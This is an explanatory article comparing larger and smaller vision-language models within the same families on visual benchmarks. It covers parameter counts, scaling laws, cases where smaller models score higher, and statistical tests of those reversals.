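# Do larger vision-language models outperform smaller ones of the same family on the same visual tasks?

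## What a model family is and what grows with its size

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, it can work out the tip from a photo of a restaurant bill. Developers usually release these models in families, with several sizes that share a name and broadly the same design and training recipe. A model's size is its number of parameters, the learned numbers inside the network, and its name usually includes this figure. Gemma 3 4B has about 4 billion parameters and Gemma 3 27B about 27 billion.

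Larger vision-language models mostly give better answers on visual tasks than smaller ones of the same family. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) counts the exceptions question by question across four families. Interpreting those exceptions requires knowing what developers change when they make a model larger, which is usually more than one thing.

### From an image to an answer

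MMT-Bench, a broad test of image understanding, includes a road scene with the question "Which traffic lights can you see from the image?" and the options (A) wait on, (B) red, (C) yellow and (D) green. Gemma 3, a 2025 model family from Google DeepMind, processes the image and question in a few steps. The arithmetic here follows *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

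The software resizes the picture to 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. The vision encoder, a network of about 417 million parameters, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the patch and its relation to the rest of the image. Averaging then shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, leaving 256 vectors called visual tokens. The projector, which in Gemma 3 is a single linear map, converts each visual token to the vector length the language model uses.

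The language backbone is an ordinary language model. It takes the 256 visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence, passes them through a stack of layers (34 in the 4B model) and outputs a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. If "B" is the most probable next entry, the model's answer is red.

Each visual token covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels in the resized picture. A traffic light on the far side of a junction can be smaller than that, so its colour reaches the language backbone only if it survives the averaging. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the fixed resolution can leave text unreadable and make small objects disappear. An optional method cuts such images into several crops and encodes each crop at full size.

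Other families use the same chain with different components. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba, accepts images at their native resolution and uses a small two-layer network to merge every 2 × 2 block of encoder features into one visual token, so a bigger image produces more tokens. The model also adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the backbone (Qwen team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). InternVL3.5, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, splits an image into tiles and compresses the 1,024 vectors for each tile to 256 (Wang, Gao and colleagues, *InternVL3.5*, 2025). Molmo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, encodes a shrunken copy of the whole image and, when answering, up to 24 overlapping crops of it (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, *Molmo2*, 2026).

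### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. Many of its layers contain parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Model names include both the total and active parameter counts. For example, Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active for any one token.

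Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine roughly how much arithmetic each token requires. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind lists the uncompressed weights of its 26B-A4B model at 52 gigabytes, compared with 24 for the dense 12B. Yet the 26B-A4B activates only 3.8 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as the 12B.

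Which of two models is larger can depend on whether size is measured by total or active parameters. Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B has almost four times as many total parameters as the dense Qwen3-VL 8B, but less than half as many active ones. Likewise, the flagship 235B-A22B has seven times the total parameters of the dense 32B but fewer active ones. If the 30B-A3B does worse than the 8B on some task, a larger model has lost to a smaller one by total parameters, but the result is ordinary scaling by active parameters. Saxena and colleagues rank models by total parameters and then repeat their count with active ones.

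Neither total nor active parameter count reliably predicts which model will score higher. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has more total parameters than the 12B but fewer active ones, and it beats the 12B on all five vision benchmarks that the Gemma Team reports. Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B also has more total and fewer active parameters than the 8B, but Saxena and colleagues found that it scored lower on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, with 62.4% against 65.9%.

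### Four families and their encoders

Much of the evidence on size comes from the four families below. Their weights are openly available, so outsiders can check what each model contains. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Family | Dense sizes | Mixture-of-experts sizes | Vision encoder | Encoder weights across these sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 4B | none | SigLIP2-Large, 0.3B | Differ: trained jointly with each backbone |
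| Qwen3-VL | 8B, 32B | 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | SigLIP2-SO-400M, 0.4B | Differ: trained jointly with each backbone |
| InternVL3.5 | 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B, 14B | 20B-A4B, 30B-A3B | InternViT-300M, 0.3B | Differ: trained jointly with each backbone |
| InternVL3.5 | 38B | 241B-A28B | InternViT-6B, 5.5B | Differ: trained jointly with each backbone |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | none | SigLIP, 0.4B | Identical: one frozen copy |
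| Molmo 2 | 4B, 7B, 8B | none | SigLIP 2 So400m, 0.4B | Same starting point, tuned separately |

Gemma 3 comes closest to changing only the language model between sizes. (Its 1B model is text-only.) The Gemma Team froze a single encoder, computed the vectors for every training image in advance and trained the language models on the stored results. The 4B and 27B models therefore receive the same 256 vectors for the road scene, and both lack any detail that the averaging removed. The encoder makes up about a tenth of the 4B model's parameters and 1.5% of the 27B's, so nearly all the growth is in the language backbone.

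Even here, the models were trained on different amounts of data: 4 trillion tokens for the 4B model, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B. The 12B model has roughly three times the parameters and training data of the 4B, while the 27B has more than twice the parameters of the 12B but only a sixth more data.

InternVL3.5 has the most abrupt change in encoder size. Every dense model up to 14B has a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder. At 38B the encoder grows to 5.5 billion parameters, about eighteen times as many, while the language backbone grows from 14.8 to 32.8 billion. If the 38B reads fine detail better than the 14B, either change could be responsible. The 30B-A3B would be the natural comparison for the 38B because it pairs a 30.5-billion-parameter backbone with the small encoder, but that backbone is a mixture of experts, so the backbones also differ in architecture. *Expanding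 Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that the InternVL developers first made the small encoder by distillation, training it to reproduce the outputs of the large one.

In Qwen3-VL, the vision encoder grows modestly between the 4B and 8B models, from 300 to 400 million parameters, so comparing these models tests two encoders as well as two language models. Even sizes that start from the same encoder end up with different encoder weights, because the Qwen team continues training the encoder together with each language model.

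Molmo 2 keeps the encoder design constant, and its connector (the equivalent of the projector) widens with the language model. The choice of language model can also matter a lot. The 4B and 8B use Alibaba's Qwen3, while the 7B uses OLMo, whose training data is public. Averaged over the video benchmarks that Clark and colleagues report, the 4B scores 62.8, the 7B 59.7 and the 8B 63.1. The dip at 7B has little to do with size.

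The parts of a model also grow unevenly in newer families. The two smallest Gemma 4 models have a 150-million-parameter encoder, and the 26B-A4B and 31B have one of 550 million. The 12B, which is between them in size, has no encoder, and a single 35-million-parameter matrix projects raw pixel patches straight into the language model. Researchers who want a single measure of size have to pick one component and treat differences in the others as noise. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, count only the language backbone, while noting that larger models in a series often have a different encoder and projector too.

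### What scaling laws lead people to expect

The idea that larger models do better owes much of its authority to work on text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), found that a language model's loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, training data and computation. Loss is the penalty a model incurs for giving low probability to the word that actually comes next. Zhao and colleagues restate the 2022 law as

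$$L(N,D) = e_{\infty} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the formula to measurements, and so does $e_{\infty}$, the loss that would remain however large both quantities became. Suppose $\alpha$ were 1/3. Multiplying the parameters by eight would then halve the middle term, and halving it again would take another factor of eight. Growth always helps, and each further gain costs more than the last. With positive constants, no increase in $N$ can push the loss back up. Zhao and colleagues fitted a law of the same form to vision-language models, with visual tokens in the place of training tokens.

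A law about average loss does not rule out worse results on particular tasks. For example, if a test has ten equally sized categories and a larger model gains five percentage points in nine of them but loses twenty in the tenth, its overall score still rises by 2.5 points. A reader who sees only the overall score would miss the drop.

### Rising, flat, inverse and U-shaped curves

The curve of a family's accuracy on one task against model size can take several shapes. Saxena and colleagues' measurements include an example of each.

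A rising curve means that scores increase with model size. Qwen3-VL's score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, increases at every step in size, from 87.3% at 2B to 98.0% at 235B-A22B. Scaling is flat when scores change little or not at all. On the diagram questions of AI2D, Molmo 2 scores 85.7% at 4B and 85.9% at 8B. Inverse scaling means that a larger model scores lower than a smaller one of the same family on the same task. On BLINK, Molmo 2 scores 63.5% at 4B and 59.3% at 8B.

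A curve that both rises and falls is non-monotonic. In order of total parameters, Qwen3-VL's six scores on BLINK are 54.7, 66.4, 65.9, 62.4, 66.7 and 68.8%. Without the 2B model, the curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point at the 30B-A3B. Part of this shape comes from sorting the models by total parameters. If they are sorted by active parameters instead, the 30B-A3B moves to second place, between the 2B and the 4B, and the trough disappears. Scores then climb steeply up to the 4B and vary between about 66% and 69% after that.

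Researchers found inverse scaling in text before they looked for it in images. In 2023 Ian McKenzie and colleagues published the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a curated collection of text-only tasks on which larger language models did worse. According to Saxena and colleagues, the causes McKenzie's team identified included strong priors (habits from training that override the prompt), unwanted imitation of the training text, and distractor tasks, where the model does an easier task instead of the one set. The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues extended the range of model sizes in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* and found that performance on many of the tasks began to improve again as models grew further. Putting one worked example in the prompt, or asking for step-by-step reasoning, also fixed some of the failures.

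That reply is directly relevant to vision-language families, most of which have few members. Molmo 2 has only two Qwen3-based models, so their scores can show a rise, a fall or no change with size, but not a U-shaped trend. The drop on BLINK from 4B to 8B doesn't show whether a 30B model would have fallen further or recovered.

### Chance level

Accuracy also needs to be compared with chance level, the average score from random guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A score of 60% on a two-option task is therefore only ten percentage points above chance.

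Scores at or below chance can make size comparisons misleading, as in BLINK's Forensic Detection category, where each question asks which of four images is most likely to be a real photograph. In one run by Saxena and colleagues, InternVL3.5 2B scored 23.5% and InternVL3.5 30B-A3B scored 2.3%. Random guessing would get about 33 of the 132 questions right, give or take five. The 2B model got 31, which is no evidence that it can do the task, so the 21-point gap does not show that it is the better model. The 30B-A3B model got 3, far too few for bad luck, so something must steer it away from the right answer. A fixed preference for one letter is unlikely to be the cause, because reordering the options left the score far below 25%.

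## Scores on whole benchmarks as models in a family get larger

The most direct way to test whether size helps is to give every model in a family the same questions and compare overall accuracy. Saxena and colleagues did this for 19 models from the four families, using eight standard benchmarks. One of these, MMMU, is a set of university-level exam questions with images. The researchers scored its two parts separately, so each model answered 29,386 questions across nine test sets.

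The set-up was the same for every model. The prompt asked for only the letter of the chosen option, or for a concise answer if there were no options, and no model could work through a problem in writing first. The models used greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable next token, so their answers did not depend on chance. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest member of each family.

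| Test set | Questions | Qwen3-VL, 2B → 235B-A22B | InternVL3.5, 1B → 241B-A28B | Gemma 3, 4B → 27B | Molmo 2, 4B → 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMT-Bench (broad image understanding) | 3,127 | 60.2 → 73.3 | 53.1 → 72.6 | 54.3 → 61.5 | 64.0 → 66.5 |
| MMMU, development and validation | 1,050 | 44.0 → 67.3 | 40.4 → 65.2 | 40.7 → 54.8 | 50.5 → 52.9 |
| MMMU, test | 10,500 | 41.6 → 64.2 | 37.6 → 63.2 | 39.3 → 50.6 | 46.3 → 48.0 |
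| ScienceQA (school science) | 2,017 | 87.3 → 98.0 | 84.1 → 99.5 | 78.5 → 82.7 | 97.8 → 98.1 |
| MME (yes/no questions) | 2,374 | 82.5 → 91.6 | 77.7 → 90.0 | 79.1 → 85.3 | 76.8 → 79.3 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 3,088 | 76.6 → 89.5 | 70.5 → 87.1 | 73.5 → 83.6 | 85.7 → 85.9 |
| MathVista (mathematics with figures) | 1,000 | 57.2 → 81.5 | 48.4 → 76.7 | 48.0 → 63.0 | 57.9 → 64.2 |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 1,901 | 54.7 → 68.8 | 39.9 → 57.9 | 43.6 → 57.4 | 63.5 → 59.3 |
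| MMBench (broad image understanding) | 4,329 | 84.1 → 92.5 | 77.9 → 91.7 | 80.0 → 86.7 | 88.3 → 87.9 |

The largest model has or ties for the best score in 34 of the 36 combinations of family and test set. Both exceptions are in Molmo 2, whose 4B model beats the 8B on BLINK and MMBench. The MMBench gap is about 17 questions out of 4,329, which could easily be chance. The BLINK gap is about 80 questions out of 1,901, which is unlikely to be chance.

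Across the four families, the score rises in 124 of 135 comparisons between a model and the next size up, stays the same in two and falls in nine. Six of the falls are 1.2 percentage points or less. The other three are Molmo 2 on BLINK, Qwen3-VL on BLINK from the 8B to the 30B-A3B (3.5 points), and InternVL3.5 on MME from the 8B to the 14B (2.4 points). Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B is larger than the 8B only by total parameters. InternVL3.5 recovers on MME at 38B.

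Size predicts scores much less reliably across families than within one. Molmo 2 4B scores higher than InternVL3.5 241B-A28B on BLINK and 15 points higher than Gemma 3 27B on ScienceQA.

### A steep curve and a ragged one

Qwen3-VL's scores on the MMMU test set rise with each increase in total parameters, from 41.6% to 48.7, 51.0, 56.0, 57.0 and 64.2%. On BLINK, most of the gain comes between 2B and 4B. The 235B-A22B model has almost sixty times as many total parameters as the 4B model, and it scores 15.5 points higher on MMMU but only 2.4 points higher on BLINK.

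With gains this small, sampling error matters. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which comes to about 1.1 points for a score of 66% on BLINK. If two models made their mistakes independently, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 1.5 points. Qwen3-VL's half-point fall on BLINK from 4B to 8B is therefore indistinguishable from no change. The MMMU test set has more than five times as many questions, so its standard error is only about half a point.

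Mixture-of-experts models may help explain why the two benchmarks behave differently. From Qwen3-VL 8B to 30B-A3B, which has more total but fewer active parameters, the score rises by 5.0 points on the MMMU test set and falls by 3.5 on BLINK. InternVL3.5 shows a weaker version of this pattern, gaining 1.4 points on MMMU and losing 1.2 on BLINK from the 14B to the 30B-A3B. Stored knowledge, which could depend on total parameters, may help on MMMU, while BLINK scores may depend more on how much computation each token gets. Two comparisons are too few to confirm this, and the models in each pair also differ in their training.

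Researchers found a similar split in an earlier generation of models. Mehdi Cherti and colleagues (2023) studied models in the style of CLIP, which match images to captions rather than write answers, and found that performance improved with scale following power laws. *UniBench* (2024), by Haider Al-Tahan and colleagues, tested nearly 60 vision-language models on more than 50 benchmarks. Larger models and more training data improved many abilities but did little for visual reasoning or for recognising relations between objects.

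### Diminishing returns and saturation

Most curves flatten as models grow. Gemma 3 gains an average of 6.7 points across the nine test sets from 4B to 12B but only 3.1 from 12B to 27B, and the second gain is smaller on all nine. Some of that drop is expected because the second step is a proportionally smaller increase in size, but the average gain per doubling of parameters also falls, from about 4.2 points to 2.7. Training data may account for part of the slowdown, because it grew far less in the second step than in the first.

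Scores also flatten because of saturation, which happens when a model already answers nearly every question correctly and further improvement hardly changes its score. InternVL3.5's scores on ScienceQA, from 1B to 241B-A28B, are 84.1, 91.7, 97.3, 97.5, 98.3, 99.2, 98.8 and 99.5%. The gain from the 4B to the 241B-A28B is only 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 from the 1B to the 4B, but it reduces the number of wrong answers about fivefold, from about 54 to about 10. Error rates are therefore more informative than accuracy near the top of the scale.

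At that level, errors in the answer key also start to matter. If 1% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 99%. In the Saxena study, three of the researchers checked 127 questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, and classed 15.7% as badly annotated or ambiguous by majority vote. The rate for whole benchmarks is probably lower, because questions on which models disagree tend to be faulty more often.

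Gemma 3 scores 78.5, 82.2 and 82.7% on ScienceQA, from the smallest model to the largest. The scores don't level off because the test has run out of room for improvement, since InternVL3.5 2B reaches 91.7%.

Larger models may have seen more of the benchmark questions during training, and Saxena and colleagues could not rule this out. If that happened, some of the steep gain on an old public benchmark like MMMU comes from memorization.

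### Reversals in a developer's own scores

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists many more scores for the same six sizes, with separate columns for two versions of each model. The "thinking" version writes out a long chain of thought before answering, while the "instruct" version answers without one. Most scores rise with size, but several do not.

On CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a picture, the instruct models score 88.4% at 2B, 84.9% at 4B and 80.5% at 8B. Saxena and colleagues cite this as a steady decline that the report does not discuss. The larger instruct models score higher, with 89.8% for the 30B-A3B, 94.9% for the 32B and 93.0% for the 235B-A22B, so the instruct models' curve is roughly U-shaped. The thinking models improve across the three smallest sizes, scoring 84.1%, 89.4% and 91.5%. At 8B, the thinking model scores 11 points higher than the instruct model,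 a larger gap than the instruct models' 7.9-point fall from 2B to 8B.

VLMs Are Blind consists of simple geometric questions, such as whether two circles overlap. The instruct 32B scores 87.0% on it, and the instruct 235B-A22B scores 80.4%. The thinking versions rank the same way, at 85.1% and 79.5%, so the gap is less likely to be an accident of one run. However, the 32B has more active parameters than the 235B-A22B.

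On other benchmarks, scores barely change with size. On ARKitScenes, which requires a model to locate objects in three dimensions from a single photo, the instruct models score 56.2 at 2B and 56.9 at 235B-A22B, and all the sizes in between score from 55.6 to 56.9.

Differences in training make small irregularities like these less surprising. The Qwen team improved its lightweight models by distillation from a stronger one. For the reasoning part of reinforcement learning, it also filtered the questions separately for each model, removing those the model already answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Models of different sizes were therefore trained on different questions, and a reversal between two of them can come from this stage of training as easily as from the parameter count.

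### When two evaluations disagree

BLINK appears in both sets of results, and the two don't agree on the order of the models.

| Qwen3-VL size | Saxena and colleagues | Qwen team, instruct | Qwen team, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 54.7 | 53.8 | 57.2 |
| 4B | 66.4 | 65.8 | 63.4 |
| 8B | 65.9 | 69.1 | 64.7 |
| 30B-A3B | 62.4 | 67.7 | 65.4 |
| 32B | 66.7 | 67.3 | 68.5 |
| 235B-A22B | 68.8 | 70.7 | 67.1 |

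The 8B beats the 32B by 1.8 points (about 34 questions) in the Qwen team's instruct column. Saxena and colleagues ran the same instruct models and found the 32B ahead by 0.8 points (about 15 questions). The 32B leads by 3.8 points in the thinking column. The set-up changed the 30B-A3B's score by 5.3 points, which is more than the difference between most neighbouring sizes above 2B.

Ordinary choices, such as how the prompt is worded, how the images are prepared and how software extracts the answer from a model's reply, could produce shifts of this size. Saxena and colleagues extracted answers with fixed rules and passed unclear replies to another model, GPT-5.4. They did this for 4.1% of BLINK replies, the highest rate of any benchmark and about 78 questions per model on average. Randomness in the answers could also produce such shifts. For its text-only tests, the Qwen team sampled answers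 instead of always taking the most probable token, and used a higher temperature (more randomness) for the 8B and smaller instruct models than for the larger ones.

On MMMU, the Qwen team's instruct scores run from 53.4% at 2B to 78.7% at 235B-A22B, between 9 and 17 points above what Saxena and colleagues measured on the development and validation questions. The most likely reason for the gap is that Saxena and colleagues' prompt demanded only a letter, which stops a model from working out a calculation first. Both evaluations still put all six sizes in the same order. When scores rise steeply with model size, a change of set-up can move every score by ten points without reordering the models. But on BLINK, where the models from 4B upwards are within a few points of each other, much smaller shifts can reverse a ranking.

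Tools change the comparison even more. On V*, where the answer depends on a small detail in a large picture, the instruct 4B with external tools scores 88.0%, compared with 85.9% for the thinking 235B-A22B without them. Tools bring larger gains than any single step up in size, but at every size they add less than the 16.8 points gained by going from 2B to 235B-A22B without tools. The Qwen team concludes more broadly that tools bring larger gains than size does.

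### Two newer families

Qwen3.5, the successor to Qwen3-VL, comes in a wider range of sizes. The scores below come from Qwen's model cards, the documentation released with each model, except those for the largest model, which come from an Alibaba Cloud post. Qwen reports two scores per test for the two smallest models, and the table uses the first. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU that leaves out questions text-only models can answer.

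| Qwen3.5 size | MMMU | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 49 | 31.2 |
| 2B | 64.2 | 50.3 |
| 4B | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| 9B | 78.4 | 70.1 |
| 27B | 82.3 | 75.0 |
| 35B-A3B | 81.4 | 75.1 |
| 122B-A10B | 83.9 | 76.9 |
| 397B-A17B | 85.0 | 79.0 |

A fivefold increase in parameters, from 0.8B to 4B, adds about 29 points on MMMU, while the next hundredfold increase adds 7.4. That same hundredfold increase adds 12.7 points on MMMU-Pro, so MMMU scores flatten partly because the test is too easy for these models. The only drop in the table is 0.9 points on MMMU, from the dense 27B model to the 35B-A3B, which activates far fewer parameters. The 27B also beats the 122B-A10B on two mathematics tests, by 0.4 points on MathVista and 1.8 on DynaMath.

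Across 44 rows of vision scores, the 9B beats the 4B in 41, ties in one and trails in two, by 0.2 points on the mathematics test We-Math and 0.8 on AndroidWorld, which involves operating a phone. Many of its leads are about a point. Some of the larger ones are on tests that need recalled facts, such as SimpleVQA (51.2% against 43.4%) and the medical exam MedXpertQA (49.9% against 42.9%). CountBench no longer shows a reversal, with the 4B at 96.3% and the 9B at 97.2%, but Qwen3.5 models think before answering by default, and the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL had no reversal there either.

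The 4B model also scores 92.6% on VLMs Are Blind, higher than every size of Qwen3-VL. An improved training recipe raised scores on this test more than using a larger model from the older family did.

Gemma 4's scores improve even more regularly with size. Google DeepMind gives MMMU Pro results of 44.2% for the E2B, 52.6% for the E4B, 69.1% for the 12B, 73.8% for the 26B-A4B and 76.9% for the 31B. The models rank in the same order on MATH-Vision, a set of mathematics problems with figures, where scores rise from 52.4% to 85.6%, and on OmniDocBench, where document transcription error falls from 0.290 to 0.131. On MedXpertQA, the three largest models score 48.7%, 58.1% and 61.3%, and an earlier version of Google DeepMind's model card gives 23.5% for the E2B and 28.7% for the E4B. At least the four sizes on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page were tested in thinking mode.

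The biggest jump, 16.5 points on MMMU Pro, is between the E4B and the 12B, which also differ in architecture because the 12B has no vision encoder. Even so, no larger model scores below a smaller one on any of the four tests. But four tests are few, and developers choose which scores to put on their model cards.

### Tests outside the usual benchmarks

Public benchmarks are mostly in English, and developers tune their models with them in mind. *VLM@school* (Peinl and Tischler, 2025) instead uses a test based on German middle-school material. It has 2,038 questions on 486 images in nine subjects, from physics to religion. The questions are open-ended, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score. Two language models grade each answer against a reference, and the score is the average of their grades.

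Accuracy is low. It rises by 9 to 14 points between models under 10B and models of 32B to 38B, but larger models add little or nothing. InternVL3 scores 27.9% at 8B, 32.8% at 14B, 36.9% at 38B and 38.2% at 78B. Ovis2, a family from Alibaba, scores 23.5% at 4B, 34.1% at 16B and 37.1% at 34B. Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, rises from 32.7% at 7B to 43.3% at 32B, then drops to 40.9% at 72B.

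The evidence for the second half of that pattern is weak. Peinl and Tischler compressed the models above 70B from sixteen bits per weight to about four so that each would fit on one graphics processor. They report that the compressed Qwen2.5-VL 72B was faulty, so compression probably caused its drop. InternVL3 78B, which gained only slightly, was also compressed. Saturation can't explain either result, since every model scored below 45%.

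Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, built the HAERAE-Vision benchmark from 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites. Answers get partial credit against a checklist for each question. Average scores were 8.5% for models up to 4B parameters, 14.6% for 8B to 14B and 30.1% for 30B and above, with slower gains past about 10B.

These tiers mix models from different families, so they can't isolate the effect of size. All six Qwen3-VL models of 30B and above scored between 30.9% and 38.4%, while InternVL3.5 38B scored 18.0% and Ovis2 34B 18.5%. The top tier's average is high partly because it contains so many Qwen3-VL models. The full results allow a cleaner comparison within families:

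| Family | Sizes | HAERAE-Vision score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 15.5, 18.8, 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B, 7B, 72B | 8.2, 13.2, 20.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 38B | 5.4, 9.5, 14.1, 13.2, 16.0, 18.0 |

Larger models still score higher, except for a 0.9-point dip at InternVL3.5 8B, which is about as large as the variation between runs. But the gains are smaller than the differences between tier averages. InternVL3.5 gains 2.0 points from 14B to 38B, whereas the averages of the middle and top tiers differ by 15.5 points.

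The wording of the questions also affects how much size appears to matter. Many of the original posts are vague ("How do I remove this?"), so Choi and colleagues rewrote all of them to include the missing context. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, improved from 21.2% to 43.0%, and the full GPT-5 improved from 48.0% to 57.6%, which cut the gap between them from about 27 points to 15. In a pilot with 100 English questions, however, GPT-5 Nano gained 3.2 points and GPT-5 gained 4.8, so the gap did not shrink.

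## Question-by-question comparison of small and large models

Two models can get the same benchmark score by answering different questions correctly. If a 4B model and an 8B model each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, they may have solved the same 60, or the 8B model may have solved 20 that the 4B model missed and failed on 20 that the 4B model solved. To tell these cases apart, Saxena and colleagues compared the individual answers behind the overall scores above, taking the models in each family two at a time. The models had answered without reasoning first, so that extra computation would not obscure the effect of size.

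The comparisons are within subtasks, which are a benchmark's question categories. BLINK has 14 subtasks, including Jigsaw, where the model picks the piece that completes a picture. MMMU's subtasks are university subjects such as Organic Chemistry.

### Counting flips

A flip is a question that one model of a pair gets right and the other gets wrong. Take a subtask with a set $Q$ of $n$ questions. Let $c_S(q)$ be 1 if the smaller model answers question $q$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c_L(q)$ record the same for the larger model. Then

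$$\text{FlipInv} = \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}[c_S(q)=1 \wedge c_L(q)=0]$$

$$\text{FlipNorm} = \sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}[c_S(q)=0 \wedge c_L(q)=1]$$

$$\text{Net} = \text{FlipInv} - \text{FlipNorm}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. FlipInv is the number of questions only the smaller model gets right, and FlipNorm is the number only the larger one gets right. Net, the net flip advantage, is positive when the smaller model gets more questions right. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy, so the smaller model's accuracy minus the larger one's equals Net divided by $n$.

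To exclude trivial leads, Saxena and colleagues report a case of inverse scaling only if the subtask has at least 20 questions and Net is at least 5. The four families contain 47 pairs of models (15 in Qwen3-VL, 28 in InternVL3.5, three in Gemma 3 and one in Molmo 2), and 222 subtasks have at least 20 questions, which makes 10,434 comparisons.

### Two examples from one pair of models

Qwen3-VL 4B beats Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B on BLINK's Jigsaw by 84.0% to 60.0%. Over the 150 questions, their answers divide as follows:

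| | 30B-A3B right | 30B-A3B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4B right | 81 | 45 |
| 4B wrong | 9 | 15 |

FlipInv is 45 and FlipNorm is 9, so Net is 36, the largest in the study. Dividing 36 by 150 gives the 24-point gap.

The same two models also produce a case on Surveying and Mapping, an engineering subject in the MMMU test set. Of its 412 questions, the 4B correctly answers 54 that the 30B-A3B misses, and the 30B-A3B correctly answers 49 that the 4B misses. The 4B's net lead of 5 questions is just enough to count as a case and amounts to 1.2 percentage points.

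McNemar's exact test measures how easily luck could produce such splits. It ignores the questions on which the models agree and asks how the $d$ disagreements would fall if the models were equally good. Each disagreement would then be a fair coin toss, and the probability that the smaller model wins at least as many as it did is

$$p = \sum_{k=\text{FlipInv}}^{d} \binom{d}{k} \frac{1}{2^{d}}, \qquad d = \text{FlipInv} + \text{FlipNorm}$$

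On Jigsaw, $d$ is 54, and the chance of 45 or more heads in 54 tosses is about 4 in 10 million. On Surveying and Mapping, $d$ is 103, and the chance of 54 or more heads is 35%. Each result counts as one case, but only the Jigsaw result is evidence that the 4B is better at the task.

The threshold of 5 is easier to reach by luck when the models disagree more often. Suppose two equally good models disagree on 36 questions. Net is then always even, so the smaller model needs a Net of 6, which means winning at least 21 of the 36. That happens about one time in five. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of disagreements.

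| Disagreements | Narrowest split that counts as a case | Chance of a case if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 7 to 2 | 9.0% |
| 20 | 13 to 7 | 13.2% |
| 36 | 21 to 15 | 20.3% |
| 103 | 54 to 49 | 34.7% |

The gap in percentage points is an equally poor guide. A Net of 5 equals 0.45 points on a subtask with 1,109 questions and 25 points on one with 20. On MMMU's AI Content Detection, which has 20 questions, Qwen3-VL 2B beats the 4B by 30 points. Only the 2B answers 9 of those questions correctly, and only the 4B answers 3 correctly. The exact test gives $p = 0.073$, above the conventional 0.05 cutoff.

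That test raises fewer false alarms than its cutoff allows. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios where the two sides were truly equal. With a 5% cutoff, the rate averaged only about 2%. The paper recommends the mid-$p$ version of the test, which subtracts half the probability of the exact split observed. For the 9 to 3 split, mid-$p$ is 0.046, so whether this reversal is significant at the 5% level depends on the version of the test. The exact test that Saxena and colleagues use will miss some real reversals of this size.

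### How often the smaller model wins

Saxena and colleagues found 375 cases, 3.6% of the comparisons. The larger model is ahead in 74.8%.

| Outcome | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model ahead by 5 or more | 5,000 | 47.9% |
| Larger model ahead by 1 to 4 | about 2,800 | 26.9% |
| Tie, or smaller model ahead by 1 to 4 | about 2,250 | 21.6% |
| Smaller model ahead by 5 or more | 375 | 3.6% |

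If size made no difference, the top and bottom rows would be about equal. The top row is 13 times as large.

The share of comparisons that are cases is similar in Qwen3-VL (3.7%), InternVL3.5 (3.3%) and Gemma 3 (3.9%). It is 9.0% in Molmo 2, but that figure comes from a single pair of models. The share varies much more across benchmarks, from 14.4% on BLINK to 5.8% on MMT-Bench, 5.3% on MME, 5.0% on MMBench, 2.3% on MMMU, and between 1.2% and 1.5% on AI2D, MathVista and ScienceQA. Some of this variation comes from how many questions each subtask has and how often the models disagree on them, so the rates are not a clean measure of how prone each benchmark is to reversals.

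Several of the 375 cases can also reflect the same weakness in one model. For example, Qwen3-VL 235B-A22B does badly on MMT-Bench's Autonomous Driving questions and scores below all five smaller models in its family, which adds five cases. All the cases come from 115 of the 222 subtasks.

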